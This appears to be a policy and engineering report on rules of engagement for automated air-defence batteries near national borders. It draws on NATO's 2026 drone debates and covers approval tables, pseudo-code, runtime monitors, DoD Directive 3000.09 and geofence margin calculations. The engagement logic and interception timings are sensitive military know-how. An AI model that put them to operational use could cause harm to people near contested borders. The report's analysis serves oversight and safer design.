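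Public statements also differ on who makes the final decision. Pevkur named the operations centre. NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, later said the decision was up to the pilots who assess the threat. Both could be true if the centre authorises the shot and the pilot judges whether to take it. Jaak Tarien, a former head of the Estonian air force, expects a duty officer with "eyes on the screen" to decide, rather than someone reached by telephone. He added in ERR News' *Former Air Force chief* that the details would probably stay classified.

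Tarien wants to keep a person in charge because civilian aircraft fly in peacetime. A slow unidentified track may be a hobby pilot with his son on board, and Tarien says a radar track alone is not enough to rule that out. He thinks the job would be easier in wartime, with the airspace closed. Designers of automatic modes often have wartime in mind, but a border battery operates mostly in peacetime.

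Ankara did not settle the part of the dispute about caveats, the limits that each country may still place on its own forces under NATO command. One country's jets might be free to fire on a drone, while another country's jets flying the same patrol a month later would have to leave the same kind of drone alone. Allies who want caveats lifted complain that the differing rules slow SACEUR down. A NATO official told Politico that nations look to the alliance whenever a drone enters their airspace, but need to do their part by dropping the restrictions.

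The argument for caveats is that the government whose pilot fires will carry much of the blame if the shot goes wrong. In The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*, Romanian security analyst Iulian Chifu gives two reasons why allies hesitate to shoot drones down. Doing so may cause more damage than letting the drone leave or crash in a field, and governments fear that Russia will come to treat them as parties to the war. Caveats make an automated battery harder to run, though. If a different country takes over the battery every few months, its permissions may change each time, and somebody has to reload and check the settings.

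A person with delegated permission to shoot can still decline to. In late November 2026 a Russian jet-powered drone with a camera spent nine minutes over Poland. Polish forces had permission to destroy it and chose not to, according to ZAXID.NET's *Польща закликала НАТО збивати російські ракети над Україною*. A fully automatic system fires whenever its conditions are met, so a government that copies its pilots' permissions into software has ordered more shooting than it did before.

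### Poland asks to shoot over Ukraine

All of NATO's changes concerned the use of force over allied territory. In November 2026 Poland went further and asked for interceptions over a neighbour that would welcome them.

On the night of 19 to 20 November, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and about 110 missiles. Three objects came down in south-eastern Poland, at Nowy Lipowiec, Rudnik nad Sanem and Mołodycz, all roughly 30 to 60 km from the Ukrainian border. Even with the wreckage on the ground, Poland did not identify all three correctly at first. Adevărul's *Polonia le cere aliaților din NATO să doboare rachetele și dronele rusești* reports that the Polish defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, first announced two missiles and a drone, and that prosecutors then found the remains of three Kh-101 cruise missiles.

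Nobody was hurt. European troops were exercising nearby, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident a deliberate provocation. President Trump suggested that Vladimir Putin had launched the weapons at Poland by mistake, and Moscow rejected the accusations. UNIAN's *Poland Urges NATO to Step Up Defense Following the Downing of Russian* reported that Poland asked for more forces. Poland did not call for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened.

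Poland raised the idea of intercepting Russian missiles over Ukraine at a meeting of NATO ambassadors on 23 November. Some countries supported it, but the discussion was preliminary and the allies had not agreed unanimously. According to people familiar with the discussion, cited by Bloomberg and relayed in UNN's *Poland asks NATO to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine*, the plan would require unanimous agreement, warnings from Kyiv, access to Ukrainian airspace and coordination by SACEUR.

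Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that a missile approaching Polish airspace is already a direct threat, so shooting it down at Ukraine's request would be self-defence. The legal case is fairly good if Ukraine consents. The obstacle was approval, and Poland's government was divided on the chances of getting it. A deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, said that earlier talks with NATO had found the procedure "impossible".

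The Polish chief of staff, General Wiesław Kukuła, wrote to his allied counterparts on 30 November, warning that a lack of shared determination could have consequences far beyond the direct victims of Russian actions. RMF24's *Polska wysłała „stanowczo sformułowany” list do NATO. Kosiniak-Kamysz potwierdza doniesienia* reports that he also said the alliance did not have enough air-defence systems. Better rules alone might therefore not have stopped the three missiles. At the 240 metres per second used in the worked example, a missile needs at least two to four minutes to fly 30 to 60 km, and no one intercepted these three before they crashed.

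On 1 December, a day before NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels, Rutte said that the allies had debated the matter for years and that there was "no consensus", Anews reported. He added that SACEUR already had the tools to defend allied territory.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further than Rutte. On 1 December he spoke only of a country's right to shoot down missiles in its own airspace, as Defence24's *Rubio* reported. The next day he extended this right to Ukrainian airspace, provided that Poland coordinated with Kyiv. The Kyiv Independent's *'I don't see why that would be controversial'* quotes him as saying "I don't know why that would be controversial". He supported Poland's right to act but did not offer to take part. He also warned that the war could spread, and that an incident with casualties could create domestic pressure on a government to join it.

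Germany and Italy feared that Moscow would see interceptions over Ukraine as a major escalation and that the alliance could end up in the war. The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said that NATO defends every inch of allied territory and should do exactly that, "no more, no less", according to Pro TV. Canada and France were willing to discuss the proposal, as The Korea Times' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026) noted. Finland and Iceland were too, but none of the four committed itself. Several countries also worried about practical problems, including the unintended consequences of firing at moving targets over long distances, according to National Herald's *Rubio warns against widening Ukraine war as Poland urges NATO to intercept*.

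When a journalist in Brussels asked Rutte whether Poland would have to consult NATO, or get its permission, before using its own weapons over Ukraine, he declined to go into it, according to Deschide.md's *NATO, divizată în privința dorinței Poloniei de a intercepta rachetele rusești*. The right of self-defence belongs to each state, so it is reasonable to argue that Poland needs only Ukraine's consent. But a Polish interception would probably rely on allied radar aircraft, and the allies would share the consequences.

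On 3 December, Poland's defence minister, Kosiniak-Kamysz, told Polish television that any interception of missiles over Ukraine would have to be a coordinated NATO response, and that no member would act alone without a NATO decision. Kommersant's *Минобороны Польши исключило перехват ракет над Украиной без решения НАТО* (2026) reported this the next day, along with the Kremlin's description of such interceptions as confrontational. At home, Poland meanwhile plans a no-fly zone along its border with Ukraine by early 2027 and more flexible rules for engaging unidentified drones and missiles.

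Ten days of talks changed nothing, because under a unanimity rule a failure to agree counts as a refusal. That is a real form of control, and the German and Italian governments would say it worked as it should. The talks also show that no alliance can take part in the live decision about a particular missile. If allies are to have a say, they must agree beforehand on a written permission that covers the targets, the area and the period. Until they do, the battery's settings should treat the far side of the border as closed.

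### Should retaliation be automatic?

Delegating retaliation to a machine is a bigger step than delegating interception over a neighbouring country that allows it, but there is a serious argument for taking the decision to retaliate away from people altogether. The economist Thomas Schelling set out its logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Retaliation cannot undo an attack and may bring on something worse, so a sensible government might hold back. An attacker who expects this has little to fear, and the threat of retaliation fails to deter. The defender can make the threat believable by giving up its ability to hold back, because the attacker can then no longer count on its restraint.

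Suppose a successful attack is worth 30 units to the attacker, and retaliation would do it 40 units of harm. The attacker can expect to gain if the chance of retaliation is below 30 ÷ 40, or 75 percent. A hesitant government that retaliates half the time would therefore not deter the attack, but an automatic system that always retaliates would.

Interception can achieve the same thing with less risk. If the defences stop 80 percent of attacks, the expected gain falls from 30 to 6, and a chance of retaliation above 15 percent is enough to deter them. The same hesitant government now deters the attack without automating anything. Schelling thought a threat could work without being certain to be carried out. A chapter of the book covers threats that "leave something to chance", which deter by creating a real risk that events will get out of hand.

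The nearest real system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put on duty in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a reply. In outline it worked like this:

1. The leadership switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff.
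4. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers went ahead, they launched command rockets that flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the leadership did not adopt it. So the best-known "doomsday machine" kept a human decision at the last step. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, which makes it a poor example of Schelling's argument, since a threat cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Its defenders argue more convincingly that leaders who knew a reply was assured had less need to launch in a hurry on a doubtful warning, which gave people more time to think.

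That reason does not apply to a border battery, because Perimeter addressed the possibility that no government would survive to decide. After a drone hits a power station, the government still exists, so retaliation can wait for its decision, although interception cannot. The one difficult case is a mobile launcher that may fire again and then drive away, but even then a government can prepare the option to retaliate in advance and keep the final decision.

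The other objection to automatic retaliation is the risk of mistakes. Romania recorded more than 40 incursions in the first half of 2026, and a system that struck back at every one would have attacked Russia more than 40 times in six months. In the Baltic it might have attacked the wrong country, because several of the drones that NATO jets shot down there were Ukrainian ones on their way to Russia (Comănescu 2026, *NATO transformă misiunea din statele baltice*). Western officials suspect that some incursions on NATO's eastern flank were deliberate, but think that other drones had strayed. Retaliation cannot deter incursions by stray drones, since nobody chose to send them there.

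Finally, an automatic system needs an exact threshold, whereas ministers can be vague about what would trigger a reply. If the defender publishes the threshold, the attacker learns how much it can do without setting off a reply, but if the defender keeps it secret, much of the deterrent effect is lost. NATO avoids this problem by being deliberately vague. Rutte said in December that the alliance is always a little unclear about what would trigger Article 5, its collective-defence clause, because it does not want its red lines to be too clear, according to Koha Jonë's *Rusët e njohin nenin 5 të NATO-s”, Marco Rubio*.

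The case for automatic retaliation is therefore weak outside the extreme situation that Perimeter was built for. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who made the doomsday machine famous in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), rejected the machine for much the same reason, that nobody could control what followed if deterrence failed.

### Who approves what at the power station

The table below applies this to the worked example, on the assumption that the country belongs to an alliance and its government has forbidden force beyond the border without the neighbour's agreement.

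The defaults are designed to deal with jamming. If a request for approval gets no answer, the system may still fire near the station, because otherwise an attacker could disarm it by cutting the radio link. It may not fire anywhere beyond the border, so that cutting the link cannot start a war. Giving up the earlier shot across the border weakens the defense against a slow drone less than it seems to, but it is a serious loss against a cruise missile, which leaves only 50 seconds to respond after it crosses.

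In every case, the system may fire automatically only on tracks it has identified as drones or missiles under the agreed rule. Every advance permission lapses after 30 days unless the official who gave it renews it.

| Action | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Track, identify, raise the alarm | Nobody; the system always may | The system carries on |
| Shoot down a drone or missile near the station | Battery commander, by switching on automatic mode | The system fires |
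| Fire on an aircraft that may have a crew | Duty officer at the air operations centre, within limits set by the government | Automatic fire stays blocked for that track |
| Shoot the attacker down just inside the border | Duty officer, within a debris limit set by the government | The system waits and fires closer to the station |
| Fire the battery at it beyond the border | Government in advance, with the neighbour's consent and allied agreement; duty officer for each shot | The battery holds fire until the attacker has crossed |
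| Send an interceptor drone out to meet it | Same as for the battery | The interceptor waits inside the border margin |
| Chase an attack drone that has turned back | Government, case by case | The interceptor stops at the border margin |
| Strike the launch site | Government, after consulting allies | No strike |
| Disable a server abroad | Government, case by case | The defenders block the traffic on their own network |

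## Turning a written rule into machine behaviour

A patrol leader could follow the rule "do not cross the border or strike back without approval" after a short briefing, but software can't follow it until someone defines what counts as crossing, whose approval is enough, and how striking back differs from defending. Most of these are political choices that a programmer will make if the government doesn't.

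### From words to conditions

The first step is to replace each phrase with something the system can measure or look up.

| Phrase | What the system can check | What people must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| "the border" | A stored line of coordinates, moved inward by the border margin | Which map to use where the line is in dispute |
| "cross" | Whether the interceptor or missile, and the debris, should all come down behind that line | Whether debris counts |
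| "without approval" | Whether a valid message from the right official has arrived | Who may approve what, and for how long |
| "strike back" | Nothing directly | What separates it from defence |

Limits on position and time translate well into machine behaviour because engineers can estimate the errors in a navigation receiver or clock and allow for them. Limits on target class are harder to translate, but manageable if the rule requires identification by a set number of methods, such as any two of four.

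A minister who gives approval by saying "go ahead" on the telephone may mean one drone, the whole raid, or every raid until further notice. The software therefore needs an approval message that names the official, the action, the target, the area and the expiry time. It must also verify the sender, because an attacker could forge the message.

### Defaults, unknowns and conflicts

Designers must also decide what the system does when no rule fits. Under default-deny logic, it blocks every action that no rule permits. The opposite is to allow every action that no rule forbids, which is risky near a border because nobody can list in advance every shot that should be forbidden. The Sanremo handbook's restrictive approach to unlisted actions applies default-deny logic to people.

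American and NATO air-defence crews already use something similar, a set of three settings known as weapons control status. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons free" is a poor setting for an automatic battery near a border in peacetime, because it allows fire on unidentified tracks, most of which are probably harmless.

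Blocking has a cost too, so default-deny has to come with the standing permission to fire near the station when nobody answers.

A check can return yes, no or unknown, and programmers can easily mishandle the unknowns. Suppose the code reads "if the target has a crew, hold fire; otherwise fire", and the radar data don't show whether it has one. The check returns unknown instead of yes, so the program follows the "otherwise" instruction and fires. The safer version is "if the system has confirmed that nobody is aboard, fire; otherwise hold fire". Both versions give the same result when it is known whether the target has a crew, but the second also holds fire when it is unknown.

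Rules can also conflict. Suppose the battery is in automatic mode when the air operations centre orders everyone to hold fire because a lost airliner is coming through. The order to hold must take priority, so the software should check for it first. But the order only works if it arrives, and near the station the battery may not treat silence as an order to hold. An expiry time provides a backup, because the system stops when its permission runs out, even if no message gets through. The 30-day limit at the power station is far too long to help the airliner. A permission that the commander must renew every hour would work better, but it would require keeping somebody at the desk.

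### The rule as pseudo-code

The version below follows the approvals already set for the power station. A "shot" means firing at something in the air or launching an interceptor drone at it. "Near the station" means within 8 km, a figure invented for the example.

Each check returns YES, NO or UNKNOWN, and a line applies only if every check in it returns YES. The system starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies.

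ALLOW  tracking, identifying and raising the alarm

BLOCK  any shot if
         a hold-fire order is in force

ALLOW  a shot if
         the target is a drone or missile with no crew
         the hit will be within 8 km of the station
         nothing will cross the border
         automatic mode is on and its permission is in date

ALLOW  a shot if
         the target is a drone or missile with no crew
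         nothing will cross the border
         debris will stay within the government's limit
         the duty officer has approved this shot

ALLOW  a shot if
         the target is a drone or missile with no crew
         the shot and debris will stay where the neighbour allows them
         the government's cross-border permission is in date
         the duty officer has approved this shot

ALLOW  a shot at any other aircraft if
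         nothing will cross the border
         the duty officer has approved this target

ALLOW  a cross-border chase, a strike on a launch site
       or an attack on a server if
         the government has approved this action and this target

BLOCK  everything else, show the operator which check failed,
       and test again in one second
```

An interceptor launched as soon as the radar detected the attack drone would hit it 7.7 km beyond the border, so the system blocks the launch and keeps checking the meeting point. From 250 seconds after detection, that point is inside the border, and the duty officer can approve a shot if the debris is acceptable. If he does not, the automatic permission applies from 380 seconds, because the drone will be 8 km from the station at 480 seconds (24,000 ÷ 50) and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to get there. The officer therefore has about two minutes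 to approve an earlier shot.

The system keeps running its checks after launch. If the drone turns back, the predicted meeting point moves outward, the checks fail and the system recalls the interceptor. A battery usually cannot recall a missile, so its checks at launch have to allow for whatever the target may do during the flight.

The rules contain no exception for self-defence, because in software such an exception would be a standing permission to cross the border. The crew keep their right to defend themselves using manual control.

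### The American standard

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, sets a public standard for parts of this. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The last line of the pseudo-code does roughly the same.

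The area limit dates from 2023. The Department of Defense's earlier text had only a time limit, and it required testing to "ensure" the result, where the new text requires confidence in it. Scharre (2023), of CNAS, notes both changes and considers the second a softer requirement. It is softer but also more realistic, since no test programme could ensure how a weapon will behave in every battle.

The requirement does not mention borders. The commander's intention determines the area, so a weapon that fires into a neighbouring country complies if its commander meant it to. The rules of engagement still have to set the geographic limit on where the weapon may fire.

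Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives this review for some defensive systems supervised by an operator. These systems must target materiel (objects rather than people) and provide local defence against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle otherwise. They may protect a staffed installation, even from a distance over a network, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The time and area limits also apply to exempt systems.

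If the power station were American, the automatic mode of its interceptor battery would probably qualify for the exemption. It is less certain that the exemption would cover sending interceptors over the border, because it gives no distance for "local". An automatic strike on a launch site would almost certainly need the full review. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover software that disables a foreign server.

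The directive requires less human control than some official statements suggest. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its exemption for supervised systems covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves. An ally who relied on the official's description could be surprised by how an American battery works in automatic mode.

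The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 text by 3 September, 90 days after 5 June, and a review every year after that. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI*, a paper on legal controls for AI, found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had made the update. The 2023 text is therefore the one to work from, with some caution.

Opinions differ on how much will change. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed rewrite could weaken safeguards, including the geographic limits. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and warned that an adversary might provoke an incident to make the United States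 lose its bases. The rewrite could also change which weapons the rules cover. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Directive 3000.09 also calls for monitoring, to catch changes in a weapon or its surroundings that require new tests.

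### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" that checks each lethal action before the weapon fires. The governor permits an attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule obliges the robot to make it, such as an order to destroy a certain kind of target in a certain area. It then estimates the harm to civilians and may choose a different weapon or firing position to reduce that harm.

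*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), by Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, describes a prototype tested in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered at a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because its constraints protected the site. The simulation's builders had already labelled the cemetery, so the test shows that a program can apply a list of protected places, but not that it could recognise a funeral.

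Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of such designs, objects that Arkin's architecture does not specify how to decide what is permissible. Nallur also argues that no known governor could determine whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's program does produce an estimate, but it depends on values that people supplied, such as the military worth of the target.

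At a fixed site, people can do part of that work beforehand. They can survey the ground around the power station, decide where debris may fall, and give the battery a map of those areas. The machine then checks a position against the map, which it does well. The map will be wrong if somebody holds a village fair in a field that was empty during the survey.

Nallur also separates rules about what to do from constraints on what must never happen. A program that satisfies a constraint will never reach the forbidden state, provided its model of the world is right. It can also report which constraint blocked an action. Early governors written in formal logic did worse because even simple contradictions between rules made their guarantees hard to achieve.

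Weighing good outcomes against bad ones is a poor way to code a rule about crossing a border. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield gave a small humanoid robot a "consequence engine" that predicted the result of each planned action every few seconds and scored any harm as a penalty. Nallur notes that a small slip in the code could reverse the robot's priorities. A scoring system has a further flaw at the power station, because a high enough value on the station would always justify crossing the border.

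### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) have the form "if this, then do that, unless something else, in which case do another thing". In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through rehabilitation. Under one rule, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages the patient. Further exceptions cover a patient it has already encouraged and one with physical problems, for whom it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

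The system followed the rules with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real robot. But nobody was trying to deceive the robot, and a care-home robot rarely has to act within 50 seconds, so the result is weak evidence that the approach would work for a missile battery.

The format is still useful for rules of engagement, particularly because an action can have a deadline and a fallback, for example "get the duty officer's answer within 60 seconds, otherwise hold fire".

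Exceptions need an exact order of priority. De Sanctis and colleagues let the last exception that is true override the earlier ones. Consider this rule for the battery:

- Fire at a track heading for the station,
- unless it may have a crew, in which case ask the duty officer,
- unless the radio link is down, in which case hold fire.

A human reader would probably take the radio exception to apply only to aircraft that may have a crew. But if the program always applies the last exception whose conditions are met, jamming the radio link stops the battery from firing at anything, including drones. The pseudo-code avoids this by repeating the full conditions on each line, which is tedious but hard to misread.

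De Sanctis and colleagues also made their rules easy to add and remove while the robot is running. For a border battery, this is as dangerous as it is convenient, because anyone who can delete a rule can remove the one that enforces the border.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor, such as the robot's rule enforcer, is a separate program that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break the rules. The planning software can then be large, or even a language model that receives the rules as text, while the monitor stays short.

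Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a monitor of this kind, which predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, at the last moment, takes over and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. It works well partly because hitting the ground, like crossing a boundary, can be defined geometrically.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a mathematical reason to keep the monitor short. In their thought experiment, an engineer who may be untrustworthy supplies the control software for a railway switch, and a robot has to decide whether that software could ever send a trolley towards workers on the track. They prove that no program can answer this correctly for all software, even with the full source code.

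The proof rests on Alan Turing's halting problem. If a checker could always tell whether any program will eventually stop, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The checker would be wrong about that program.

Therefore, no general tool can certify every supplier's fire-control software as unable to fire across a border. Engineers can still check a particular program. A monitor that makes a fixed number of comparisons on a fixed set of inputs is simple enough to verify, although it will still allow a shot it should block if its position data are wrong.

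### Making rules of engagement executable

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to merge the order and the code. The steps are roughly these:

1. A planner writes the mission order in the usual format and pairs paragraphs with exact rules. Each rule states a condition, an act that it permits or forbids, and any notice required.
2. The officer who approves the order signs it electronically, and the signed version is the one the machine runs.
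3. Before each action a checking program allows it, refuses it or refers it to a named officer.
4. Some of the rules run on a chip inside the vehicle, so they still apply if the radio fails. The vehicle's authority lapses at limits fixed beforehand.

The design could also require several officers to separately approve one kind of shot, and it could record each ally's caveats. When a battery passes from one ally to another, the new country could then load a signed set of permissions instead of retyping settings.

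The method proposed by Blycha and colleagues is so far only a design. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing among their open questions. The method also needs exactly defined conditions. It could enforce "no fire beyond this line", but someone would have to specify what to measure before it could enforce "no retaliation".

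### Why "no retaliation" is harder than "no crossing"

The positions and movements of the objects involved determine whether a shot crosses the border, but whether it is retaliation depends on what has already happened, what the attacker will do next and what the shot is for.

The pseudo-code avoids the problem by requiring government approval before the system fires at the ground. "No automatic fire at ground targets" is easy to check, but it is only a substitute for "no retaliation". It blocks some strikes that the law would allow, such as one on a launcher that is about to fire again, and people could die if the launcher fires before the government answers. It also lets the battery shoot down a drone that has turned for home but has not yet left the country. This error is minor, since the drone has no crew and is over the defender's own territory.

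The obvious way for software to determine when an attack is over is to use a timer that restarts with each drone. If a launcher sends a drone every six minutes, a five-minute timer will run out after each one, and the software will classify the attack as over before the next drone is sent. With a ten-minute timer, the software will classify the attack as continuing until ten minutes after the last drone.

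The timer works less well when the launcher is farther away. Suppose the launcher is 200 km beyond the border, 180 km outside the radar's range. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes an hour to come within range. If the launcher sends ten drones, one every six minutes, the last leaves 54 minutes after the first. The radar detects the first drone at 60 minutes, by which time the launcher may already have driven away. Under a rule that allowed strikes on the launch site "while the attack continues", every strike could therefore land after the launcher had left.

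A human commander has the same radar and the same old information, so lack of information limits people as well as machines. Englert and colleagues make a similar point with another trolley story, in which a bystander shoots a saboteur without knowing that rust has already jammed the switch. But a commander can ask for a satellite picture or telephone the other side, and can recognise that the question has changed from stopping an attack to retaliating for one.

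### Can speed and heading replace intent?

Commanders cannot observe hostile intent directly, so they infer it from how an aircraft flies. A program can measure the aircraft's speed, heading and height more accurately than they can. Some therefore argue that the software only needs to check these proxies and does not need to understand intent.

Speed alone is a poor way to tell weapons from civilian aircraft. The attack drone flies at 50 metres per second, and many light aircraft cruise at 50 to 60. The cruise missile flies at 240 metres per second, close to the speed of an airliner. Height usually distinguishes the missile, which flies low, from the airliner, but it does not distinguish the drone from a hobby pilot's plane.

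Heading is easy to disguise. A drone can fly toward somewhere else until its final turn, and if it turns 3 km from the station, the defenders have 60 seconds left. An innocent pilot bound for an airfield behind the station will be on a suspicious heading the whole way.

Even a good proxy can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a proxy catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. In a peacetime month, when 1,000 harmless tracks and two attack drones come within range, it would flag about ten harmless tracks and two attackers, so five in six alarms would be false. In a wartime month with closed airspace, 100 attack drones and only ten harmless tracks, almost all of its alarms would be correct. A battery that performed well in war could therefore be dangerous on a quiet border with the same settings.

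In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of the way it was flying. The system's criteria for identifying these missiles covered many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transmitter had probably failed, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

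Proxies such as speed and heading do work for one part of the power station's rule. If the system has confirmed that a drone has no crew, and the drone is inside the border and approaching the station, the defenders can usually justify shooting it down whether it is attacking or lost. The proxies then only have to show that the drone may reach the station, which is not enough to justify force on the other side of the border.

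## Keeping interceptors and drones on the right side of the border

The power station's rules allow a shot only if nothing will cross the border. For an interceptor drone, a geofence performs most of that check. The drone's software stores the permitted area as a polygon of map coordinates, often with a minimum and maximum height. Throughout the flight, the software compares the drone's estimated position with the polygon, and if the drone is about to leave the area, it triggers a response such as turning back.

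The polygon in the software has to lie inside the real border, because a drone that only starts its turn at the border will finish it in the neighbouring country. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) explains that a fence around a no-fly zone keeps drones out of places they may enter if it is too large, and lets them into places they may not enter if it is too small. At a border, letting a drone across is much the worse mistake, so whoever draws the polygon should leave out some home territory rather than include any foreign territory. Where the border follows a winding river, for instance, the polygon's straight edges should stay on the home side, even though this leaves home territory in some of the bends outside the polygon.

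Most commercial drones run the geofence on the same computer and sensors as the autopilot, so one fault can disable both. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe a NASA prototype that avoids this, called Safeguard, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. Safeguard is a separate unit that monitors the drone's location during flight with its own position sensors. It uses three nested lines. At the warning line, it signals the autopilot or pilot to turn away. At the terminate line, it can cut the motors. The outermost line is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. The terminate line lies as far inside the hard boundary as the drone could travel after losing power, and Safeguard recalculates that distance during the flight.

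In 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an American unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington.

### The border margin

The border margin is the sum of four distances. For an interceptor flying at 80 metres per second:

| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Assumed | 10 m |
| Reaction delay | 80 m/s × 2 s | 160 m |
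| Turn | 80² ÷ 29.4 | 218 m |
| Debris | Assumed | 500 m |
| Total | | About 890 m |

The turning radius is speed squared divided by sideways acceleration. A drone heading straight for the border when it starts to turn gets one radius closer before it is flying parallel to the border. The sideways acceleration of 29.4 m/s² is three times the acceleration of gravity, which an agile interceptor might manage but a survey drone would not.

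Civil regulators use nearly the same calculation. FOCA's *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, guidance from the Swiss civil aviation office, adds 3 m for satellite error, 3 m for holding position, 1 m for map error, the distance flown during one second of reaction time, and the distance needed to turn. For a winged drone at 30 metres per second, the total is 196 m, including 159 m for the turn. FOCA assumes that winged drones bank by no more than 30 degrees. With that limit, the power station's interceptor would need 1,130 m to turn, and its margin would grow to 1.8 km. Better satellite navigation would save only a few metres, so an interceptor that turns tightly would do more to narrow the margin.

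Some planners use a set number of seconds of flight instead of doing the full calculation. FOCA's rule of thumb is 10 seconds at cruising speed, or 800 m for the interceptor before any allowance for debris. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) considered 20 seconds for fast drones, which would be 1,600 m. These margins are sensible for an operator who doesn't know exactly how the drone turns, but a battery's designers should know this and be able to do the full calculation.

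How far debris travels depends heavily on height, so the software should increase the 500 m allowance as the interceptor flies higher. FOCA calculates the horizontal distance a rotor drone travels after losing power, ignoring air resistance, as speed × √(2 × height ÷ 9.81). An interceptor flying at 80 metres per second at a height of 200 m would fall for 6.4 seconds and travel 510 m. From 1,000 m, it would travel 1,140 m. A winged interceptor also has to lose its lift, because with a glide ratio of 10 it could otherwise glide 2 km from a height of 200 m.

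Wind can carry a falling drone farther. NASA (2020) shut down two multirotor drones in flight to study how they fall, including the effect of wind. A tailwind of 15 metres per second also adds roughly 100 m to the distance an interceptor covers while it reacts and turns.

The margin also has to cover periods without satellite navigation. The drone can then estimate its position from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, but the estimate drifts. If it drifts by 5 metres per second, a 60-second outage adds 300 m and brings the margin to about 1,190 m. Assuming a steady drift rate is reasonable only for short outages. If a constant accelerometer error caused the 300 m, the drift after two minutes would be 1,200 m rather than 600 m.

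Against a slow drone, the margin delays the defenders only slightly. An interceptor that takes off 250 seconds after detection meets the attacker right on the border. Taking off at 279 seconds moves the meeting point 890 m inside the border, and taking off at 289 seconds moves it 1,190 m inside. The defenders lose at most 39 seconds of their 640-second warning time, and they still meet the attacker almost 11 km from the station.

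### Chasing a drone that has turned back

A pursuit needs far more room. Suppose an attack drone turns for home with a 2 km lead over an interceptor. The drone flies at 50 metres per second and the interceptor at 80, so the interceptor closes the gap at 30 metres per second. It catches the drone after 67 seconds, having flown 5.3 km. With the larger margin of 1.19 km, the interceptor may start the chase only if it is at least 6.5 km from the border.

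The interceptor must fly about 2.7 km to close each kilometre of a retreating drone's lead. An interceptor launched from the station has 10.8 km before it reaches the margin, so it can catch the drone only if the lead is 4 km or less. If the lead is longer, the system should not pursue, because the drone would escape and the armed interceptor would have to turn round in full view of the neighbour's radar.

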